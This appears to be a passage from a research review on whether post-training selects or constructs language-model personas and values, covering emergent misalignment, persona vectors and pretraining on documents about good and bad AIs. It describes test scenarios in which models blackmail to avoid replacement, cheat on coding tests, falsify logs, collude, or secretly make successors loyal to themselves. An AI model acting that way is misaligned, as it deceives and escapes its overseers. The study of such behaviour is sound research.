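*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question because it starts from the Assistant itself. The researchers had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They averaged the activations over the replies that stayed in character to get a vector for each role. They then subtracted the average of the role vectors from the model's average activation when it answered as its usual self. The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from other characters towards the default Assistant.

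The Assistant's good behaviour depends partly on this direction. Prompts that told the models to play a harmful character got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant reduced that rate substantially. In two of the models, preventing activations from falling too low along this direction cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

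To see what the axis represented before post-training, the researchers extracted it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose, and the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

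For Gemma, they also fed the assistant's role-played replies through the base model and found nearly the same main dimensions of variation among characters. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both models processed the same text, so the base model only had to recognise differences between characters that were already in the text.

The steering result also has a gap, because Lu and colleagues steered only from assistant to base. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which a refusal direction from a post-trained model also worked in its base model, but reports that a refusal direction from the base model had limited effect on the post-trained one. So a direction can work in a base model even though post-training has substantially changed the direction the assistant uses. Because developers train refusal directly and heavily, it may be where one should most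 expect to find construction.

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tracked a bad disposition instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. This second network breaks activations down into a dictionary of features, here 2.1 million, of which only a few are active at once. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, which made it malicious in general, and compared the features' activity on 44 prompts before and after. They steered the model with 1,000 of the features that had become more active and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its behaviour.

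Of the ten, the one they call the "toxic persona" feature controlled the malicious behavior most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model already represented.

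*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature associated with attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering three of the models with random features whose activity had risen during fine-tuning almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the network.

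Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, for text that activates the harmful features. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

This result counts against a crude version of selection in which activating a villain feature during training is enough to bring out a villain. It fits Marks and colleagues' version better, because a harmful reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant and a story about a villain is not. But the machine-written pairs differed from the stories in both wording and structure, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

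### Values expressed at each stage

Studies of what models say find a larger role for post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models through SFT and preference training. At regular checkpoints, they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

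SFT moved these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. Neither dataset is meant to teach political views. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat passed on the older chatbot's tendency not to take sides.

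Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less. The researchers call the drift minimal, which is fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where support rose by 20 points under one algorithm and 27 under another. They suspected that the better and worse replies in these datasets rarely differ in stance, so they built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised support on immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred stance, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when that was preferred. PPO, a form of RL that penalises departures from the starting model, again changed almost nothing at its usual setting.

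The uneven DPO result may not be evidence of selection, even though training amplified the stance the model already favoured, because percentage points can mislead here. Suppose, with invented starting points, that support rises from 40% to 93% while opposition rises from 5% to 50%. Training multiplies the odds by about 20 in both cases, so its effect is equally strong, but only support becomes dominant.

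Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, measured a much broader set of values in OLMo 3 7B. They used 43,960 queries, each of which makes the model favour one of two values from a list of 265. A judge compares the reply with sample answers and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value, and the value with the higher score wins. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which works like a chess rating. It gives each value i a score sᵢ such that

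P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Such rankings summarize some models better than others. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* reports that the rankings predicted unseen comparisons with 62.4% accuracy for o4-mini and 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

In OLMo 3, SFT on ordinary instructions raised the ranking of values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for a user's age. DPO then lowered them and raised others, including luxury and sexual freedom. An earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning changed the ranking less, and RL changed it least, probably because its tasks had answers a program could check.

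| Measurement | SFT | Preference training | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of trait vectors on OLMo 3 7B (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Weaker for impolite only | Weaker for evil and sycophantic | Slightly weaker |
| Value rankings of OLMo 3 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Safety-related values rise | Safety-related values fall | Little change |
| Stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models (Bhatia and colleagues) | Large, early shifts | Mostly small with standard data, large with opposed pairs under DPO | Mostly small |

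The first two rows of the table concern the same assistant. DPO made it harder to push towards evil but more willing to go along with unsafe requests. These results are compatible because a model can comply with a dangerous request out of eagerness to help, without malice. Someone who looked only at the evil vector would have concluded that DPO made the model safer.

Sun and colleagues also found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. A refusal is the top-scoring reply for many of the 265 values, so refusing less often changes the scores for all of those values. Before training, they could predict the changes from the DPO data with a rank correlation of 0.741, but they think the prediction mostly picks up refusal. When they rewrote the queries so that refusing was no longer a suitable answer, value changes still followed the old pattern, though less closely.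 The pattern that remains is more interesting for the selection account, under which related traits should change together.

None of this shows that SFT built the values it shifted. A base model was trained on text by many supporters and opponents of immigration, and it can write as either. Its low ranking for safety means it usually continues a harmful request as written, but it may still represent many people who would have refused. These studies show when an assistant begins to express a value consistently. To learn where the value came from, researchers would also have to measure which characters the base model can produce and how readily.

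### The coin-flip test

The coin-toss result looks like a better candidate for a preference built in post-training, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the outcome that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues ran 50 versions, pairing five tasks the model tends to choose with five it tends to avoid. They also swapped which task went with heads, which rules out a simple preference for the word "heads".

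However, 50% is the right answer for a fair coin, whatever anyone wants. A base model could represent a character who would much rather do a probability puzzle than plan a mass poisoning and still predict the coin correctly. Its even odds therefore show only that the preference didn't influence this prediction, not that the preference was missing. At a minimum, post-training added a link between the Assistant's preferences and events in the user's half of the conversation.

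If the Assistant's traits leak into the user's words, the result is compatible with selecting an existing character and then applying it too widely. Marks and colleagues also offer two other explanations. The network may have learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like, or it may have adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. The latter would be strong evidence of construction.

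The model may simply have learned to avoid text that leads to dangerous content, since the avoided task in the published example is dangerous as well as unwelcome. Pairs of harmless tasks, one that the model likes and one that it finds tedious, would show whether it also avoids tasks that are only unwelcome. It would also help to ask the base model directly which task a conscientious professional would choose, and to repeat the coin test after each stage of an open model's post-training.

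### Concepts, values and the missing control

Finding a direction for a concept in a model doesn't show that the model holds that concept as a value. A network needs some representation of cruelty to follow a crime novel, just as it needs one of French to read French. Steering with the French direction would make it write French, but wouldn't show that it prefers French. Similarly, the evil vector works in the OLMo 3 assistant although the assistant is rarely evil. Evidence that a value depends on an inherited direction would have to show that the model uses the direction when it makes its own choices, and that removing the direction changes those choices. The work on the Assistant Axis and the toxic persona provides some of this evidence.

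The search for features also favours inherited ones. Marks and colleagues give one reason, that inherited features may be easier to interpret, but there are others. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. A feature that post-training created would be inactive or rare in that text, so the dictionary might have no entry for it. Vetter and colleagues picked their candidates by searching the features' explanations for themes such as manipulation and sarcasm. Most of the features that had shifted concerned other things, such as the structure of a prompt or conversation. Their random controls show that the candidates had unusually strong effects, but a new feature missing from the dictionary could not appear among either the candidates or the controls.

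The finding that fewer than 1% of features are specific to post-trained models is not strong support for selection, because even a few new features could matter. One percent of a dictionary as large as GPT-4o's would be 21,000 features, and Wang and colleagues showed that one feature can turn an assistant malicious. A fairer search would train the dictionary on activations from both the base model and the assistant, include plenty of the assistant's own conversations, and rank features by their effect on behaviour before anyone interprets them.

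The persona-vector studies lack a more basic control, a trait known to be absent from pretraining. All four traits that Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose are common in human writing. Their method also starts from a description of the trait, and a capable base model can act out a description of a character that was not in its pretraining text. The method might therefore produce a usable vector for an assistant that trusts a verified copy of itself no more than a verified stranger, even if no character in that text behaved that way.

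OLMo 3 would be a good model for this control because its training data are public, so researchers can search them for the trait. They would match the unfamiliar trait with a familiar one that is about as easy to describe and act out, extract vectors for both at the same checkpoints, and test them on the finished assistant. If the unfamiliar vector appears just as early and transfers just as well, the method detects what a model can represent, and the existing results provide little evidence about which dispositions pretraining supplied. If only the familiar vector does so, the claim that post-training inherits its personas becomes much stronger.

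## Which untaught traits appear after narrow training

An experimenter can also train a model on one disposition and check whether others that accompany it in the pretraining text appear too, as the selection account predicts. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The number of states has no logical connection to bird names, but people who used those names lived when there were 38. If training built habits piece by piece, the model should have learned the old names and still said that there are 50 states.

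### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. By that measure, the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, and training on secure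 code did not cause it.

In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model gets the same practice at writing bad code either way, so the code alone can't cause the broad misalignment. Selection explains this result well. Suppose a saboteur is ten times as likely as an honest assistant to supply insecure code that nobody asked for. Each example then multiplies the saboteur's odds by ten. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters supply it, and the odds barely change.

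The control may not work in every model. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two datasets, the versions trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is, if anything, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, where unrequested insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared, and a step on ordinary chat data pushed the model further still. At this scale, the control is only weak evidence for selection.

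### Whether harmfulness is simply easy to learn

The effects of narrow training may also spread because a general change towards harmfulness is easy to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the training algorithm finds the broad solution more easily than a narrow one. This can also explain the requested-code control, since a helpful model will already write insecure code for a class, so training has little to change and need not make the model harmful.

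Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution. They found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, as expected if the broad solution is the easy one. But they could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. They could even do this with activity from the pretrained model. So how the misalignment spreads depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

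The two readings overlap, because pretraining may make the general change easy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world where the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. They varied the share of the data that showed the "misaligned" variant of each task from 32.5% to 100%. This share affected how broadly misalignment spread for a hard task but made little difference for an easy one. Every condition included some exposure to the misaligned variant, so the experiment can't show whether the easy change needed pretraining at all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used natural language, found that changing the pretraining data about AI did not protect against emergent misalignment.

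The two readings differ more clearly on which untaught behaviours should appear. If the model learns one general kind of harmfulness, the same bad behaviour should appear whatever the training data. If it selects a character, the untaught behaviour should depend on which character the data suggest. The bird-name result favours selection, since claiming there are 38 states isn't harmful. Vetter and colleagues also found several kinds of misalignment in one model, Gemma 2. When they amplified each of its three strongest features, one produced demands for worldwide worship, another produced rigid moral claims about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilisation.

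Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a Qwen model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful, and then asked it unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong answers, the model gave misaligned replies 4% of the time, and after training on the most wrong answers, over 60% of the time. The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 recent facts in two ways. The first method used training replies from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The second used replies from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. The first method caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was greater for facts whose true version the trained model still represented more strongly, with a correlation of 0.96 under the first method.

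Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true. The result also fits selection, because someone who states falsehoods is a liar if they know the statements are false and mistaken if they believe them. But the persona vectors for traits such as dishonesty and evil were about equally active on both datasets. If the two methods did select different characters, persona vectors, the standard tool for measuring character traits, did not detect the difference.

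The character that emerges isn't always coherent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), a Qwen model trained on six kinds of bad behaviour sometimes described itself as misaligned and sometimes gave harmful answers while identifying as an aligned AI. A defender of selection could say that a deceptive villain would also claim to be aligned, but this is convincing only if the defender predicts beforehand which datasets will select honest villains and which will select deceptive ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to simulate different characters, in which case some of the bad behaviour would come from damage rather than selection.

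Nadaf's strongest experiment tested whether the spread depends on structure that existed before the narrow training. Nadaf first had the original model process the same replies twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. A small set of internal directions distinguished the two speakers across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout the narrow training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment can't show that they are specifically responsible for the spread. The original model had also been through post-training, which may have created these directions.

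### Training on beneficial traits

If teaching a model one bad behaviour also produces others, teaching it a good one should produce other good ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, published by OpenAI in June 2026. They wrote conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as medicine, law and engineering. In one, a user who is about to publish a health article asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real. The scoring rules reward a clear retraction and penalise invented references. These conversations made up 5% of the RL data for one model, and a comparison model received the same amount of RL with only the standard data.

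The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, by 9.1 percentage points on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the special conversations covered only health, and the trained model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, for example, rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

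As in the requested-code experiment, one control used the same conversations but changed what the training rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the beneficial traits, scores improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When they instead rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, scores improved significantly on none of them. The improvement therefore came from what the training rewarded, since exposure to the hard cases was not enough to produce it.

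More frequent refusals do not explain the improvement. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The traits also held up fairly well under pressure. A prompt to play a bad medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and cut the score of the model trained on beneficial traits from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the trained model had not become harder to steer in general. The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On one set of alignment questions, the model trained on beneficial traits lost 0.07 points, while a model from before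 RL lost 0.46. On a test of health advice, the losses were much closer, at 0.31 and 0.35. However, because the second model had received no RL, any large amount of RL might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training can entrench a persona to different depths, and that RL may entrench it more deeply than a few steps of supervised fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that training in one field can improve conduct in others. It is weaker evidence that *untaught* traits appear, because the health conversations already rewarded honesty, and a model that stops cheating on code may be applying that same honesty. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests also rose and fell together only slightly, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. We would expect a stronger correlation if good traits came as a set. The experiment also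 started from a model that had already been post-trained, so the good character that RL strengthened may come in large part from that earlier training.

### Characters who resemble the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers chose which character had a trait. They fine-tuned models on short stories about people and tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations. In one experiment, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed this behavior, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude and in none with a user who stayed polite.

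The Assistant also picked up preferences that no character expressed in words. In some stories, the helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but with body language that suggested a dislike of them. After training on these stories, the Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Those last stories also raised its preference for logic puzzles over comforting films and books from 36% to 61%, while the stories suggesting dislike lowered it only to 32%. None of the stories had covered that choice, so training on one preference also changed another.

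To find out which characters matter most, the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks with the same trigger. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. A second dataset swapped the two quirks. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When prompted to be dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive characters' quirk. So the model had learned both quirks, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared. The pattern largely held in a base model too, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

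Neither account fits this result neatly. Probably no character in the pretraining text talked about bees whenever someone said "don't", so the combination was new. The stories were also about other people, so they gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. The researchers therefore think their results complicate the persona selection model, and describe the transfer as matching between similar internal states. A moderate version of selection can accommodate this if the model built a new quirk and then applied it to characters it already represented as similar.

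### Planting the link first

An arbitrary link between traits that researchers plant in the training data makes a better test than one that already exists in the pretraining text, because they know its strength and can reverse it. Cruelty and dishonesty, for example, go together in many stories, but they also share a general meaning, and a model might learn both easily for that reason alone. Researchers also don't know exactly how strong that link was in the training data.

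Suppose researchers write a set of documents in which 90% of people who fold maps neatly distrust unsigned letters, but only 10% of people who crumple maps do. They write a second set with the percentages swapped. They train one copy of a base model on each set, then give both copies the same fine-tuning, in which the Assistant prefers neatly folded maps and letters never come up. If both kinds of people were equally common in the documents, distrust should start near 50% in both copies. If fine-tuning fully selected the neat folder, distrust would rise towards 90% in the first copy and fall towards 10% in the second. If distrust were just easy to learn, it would rise in both. Weakening the link to 60% and 40% should shrink the effect by a predictable amount.

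A few experiments use parts of this design. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers first taught a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on more German replies, with a prompt that called it either Alice or a helpful assistant, and measured how often it used German under other prompts. They conclude that some prompts may limit the spread of a behaviour only because of associations from earlier training. But the link they had taught was between a name and a language, which is simpler than a link between two traits.

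*Story Imprinting* comes closer with an experiment on universities. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the university on a character's sweatshirt or coffee cup, and filled it with an elite name such as Yale or a less prestigious one. In one dataset, the characters with elite names argued for putting future generations first, and the others argued for helping people alive today. After training on it, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of free answers, compared with 21.1% when the pairing was reversed and 27.5% when it was random. Because the researchers reversed the link, the content of the beliefs alone can't explain the difference. But they relied on the Assistant's existing resemblance to elite graduates, which may have come from pretraining or post-training, instead of training it on one of the linked traits.

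### How regular the spread is

Two studies from late 2026 measured how widely a taught behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a behaviour learned under one system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) also appears under others. The paper cites a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" prompt, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.

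Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 prompts. They define narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

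They then changed the distance deliberately by training a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to respond as it would with no prompt, before teaching it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. Without the first step, cheating was 18.5 points more common under the mentor prompt than elsewhere, but adding that step eliminated the gap. This suggests that training spreads widely if it reaches the default Assistant, but stays with a special character if it reaches only that character. However, the behaviour that spread to new contexts was the cheating the model had been taught, and no untaught trait appeared. The default Assistant is also largely a product of post-training, so the study provides little evidence about where its traits came from.

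Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field and measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed a simple formula:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate of the behaviour in the trained field and p_new is its rate in a new field. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope β measures how quickly the rate in the new field rises with the rate in the trained one. For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. A line fitted to four models also predicted the fifth, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect.

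Changing common settings such as the learning rate and the length of training mostly moved models along the line, but training only some layers changed its slope, β. When unsafe medical advice spread to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 if the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. With an invented α of −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 62% of the time if its first three layers were trained and 49% if its last three were. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour was about as common in new fields as in the trained one.

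The strictest version of selection doesn't easily explain the effect of layers. The same training examples provide the same evidence about the Assistant's character, so an ideal reasoner would draw the same conclusion wherever the network stores it. A defender can reply that changes to the last layers may alter the model's answers without changing its representation of the character. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a related idea by steering the model at different layers. Steering had its strongest effect in the middle of the network, but the slope showed no steady trend with depth, so the reason for the layer effect remains unclear.

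Even if training on one trait always brought out another, that would show only that the model had linked the two, and a value includes more than such links. An honest assistant also needs tendencies that determine how much it will give up for honesty and whether it will stay honest when a lie would protect someone. Training on honest health advice could bring out an existing link between honesty in medicine and honesty in programming, while also using graders' scores to teach the model those trade-offs for the first time. The helpful Assistant that sabotages people who insult it is a similar mixture, since helpfulness and revenge are both common in human writing, but the model learned to combine them this way from the stories. To find out whether a value was complete before the narrow training, researchers would have to test the base model on the same trade-offs.

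## Changing what the pretraining data say about AI

Narrow fine-tuning changes only the end of training. Researchers can also vary pretraining, by training several base models on slightly different text, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing the finished assistants. The assistants should differ considerably if post-training selects values, and end up much alike if it builds them.

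Most experiments of this kind vary how the pretraining text describes AI. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, so documents about AI systems are the most obvious evidence about how it should behave. Researchers also worry that, because a lot of writing about AI describes machines that deceive or attack people, a model trained on it might behave the same way when it plays an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

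### Documents about good and bad AIs

The first controlled experiment on this was *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Each version had 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text and 50 billion of midtraining. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which were about AIs that misbehave for one version and AIs that behave well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

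The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots. In each, an AI faces a choice, picks the aligned or the misaligned option, and has reasons for avoiding the other.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety were the basis for 2,671 of the scenarios. For each of these, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents in each direction. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training data.

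All the models then received the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The researchers also trained versions that received the documents late, either only in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Both before and after post-training, the researchers told the models in the prompt that they were AIs.

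| Added documents | When | Article questions, before → after post-training | Textbook questions, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% → 41% | 40% → 39% |
| None, AI text removed | – | 31% → 31% | 22% → 26% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 51% → 27% | 40% → 19% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67% → 47% | 60% → 41% |
| Misaligned AIs | After midtraining | 74% → 48% | 68% → 43% |
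| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9% → 12% | 6% → 10% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6% → 20% | 4% → 20% |
| Aligned AIs | After midtraining | 1% → 14% | 1% → 14% |

After identical post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action on 12% of the article questions, compared with 41% for the model with ordinary text. The gap was just as large on the textbook questions. A prompt that called the model "helpful, honest, and harmless" lowered both rates, to 9% and 34%. The selection account predicts this strong dependence on pretraining data.

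However, the model trained on aligned documents already behaved well before post-training, and post-training made it slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety data didn't match the tests. The data taught the models to refuse dangerous requests from users, while the test scenarios were about AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. So the experiment shows that documents can give a base model a disposition and that ordinary post-training leaves much of it in place. It is weaker evidence about where a disposition comes from when it appears only after post-training. A better test of that would use post-training aimed at the value in question. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that identical alignment training could produce different values depending on the documents used in midtraining.

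The effect of the documents was also fairly narrow. The researchers tried two sets of stories in midtraining. One set rewrote public-domain fiction to include good AIs, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. Both sets worked much less well than the main documents, which were about specific dilemmas. If the models were inferring what kind of character an AI is, stories about an admirable one should have helped more. Tice and colleagues suggest that most of a story is about things other than its AI, and that similarity between the main documents and the test questions may explain much of the difference. The main documents also barely changed the models' scores on a standard personality test, and post-training removed most of their effect on a test of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

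### Two results that fit selection less easily

Documents about misaligned AIs had opposite effects depending on when the models received them. Receiving them late in training made the finished assistant more misaligned than the ordinary one. The model that received them throughout training started out slightly more misaligned than the ordinary one but ended up less misaligned, making misaligned choices on 27% of the article questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary assistant.

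On the strict conditioning view, identical post-training is identical evidence, so it should multiply the odds of misaligned behaviour by roughly the same factor in every model. It multiplied them by about 0.86 in the ordinary model, 0.35 in the model with misaligned documents throughout, and 1.4 in the one with aligned documents throughout. The comparison is rough because the prompts before and after post-training were not identical, and the documents may have changed the characters themselves as well as the weight the model gives each one. Each run took about 20,000 processor-hours, which was too much for the researchers to repeat, so they had only one run per condition and could not measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

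Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the four main models on subtly bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. All four became broadly misaligned, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and no version was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the model trained on documents about aligned AI recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

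This is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. A model with a strong prior that AIs are good should be harder to misalign, but a fine-tuning set with thousands of examples would overwhelm that prior, since ten examples that each double the odds of a malicious character make up for a thousandfold difference in rarity. The bad character may also be a reckless human adviser, which the documents about AI don't cover. It would be more informative to fine-tune on 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples and check whether the models become misaligned at different points. O'Brien, one of the researchers, has since reported modestly positive results from a different approach, in which earlier training gives the model a way to explain away misbehaviour it later learns.

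### A test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a more capable model, with post-training closer to what a commercial model receives. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and left the third without this training. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

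On the multiple-choice scenarios from Alignment Pretraining, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three made aligned choices much more often. The gap also narrowed on the textbook questions, which are a little further from the training documents.

The next seven tests used conversations and measured, among other things, whether the models deceived users, followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, or removed safety checks to make a program faster. The version with aligned documents and the version with misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the tests. The version with aligned documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the version with misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health,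 education and law. Both versions did at least as well as the one with no documents on all seven tests, and much better on those two.

In the last tests, the models acted as agents. In some they had chances to break rules secretly, and in others they were given coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly. The version with aligned documents did best on two tests, about falsified logs and collusion between agents, and worst on one about checking a long document.

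The content of the documents therefore mattered on questions much like the documents, but made almost no consistent difference on less similar tests. A model that had learned what kind of character an AI is should have carried that character into conversations and coding tasks. The model may instead have learned something closer to how AIs behave in stories about AI safety. OpenAI acknowledges that using more of these documents, or introducing them earlier, might have had a larger effect. Its researchers also tested only one kind of material and did not try, for instance, direct demonstrations of good behaviour.

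AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents reporting either that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks or that it never does. The documents saying that it cheats made cheating more likely. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour removed most of the difference, while training that taught only a format left some of it.

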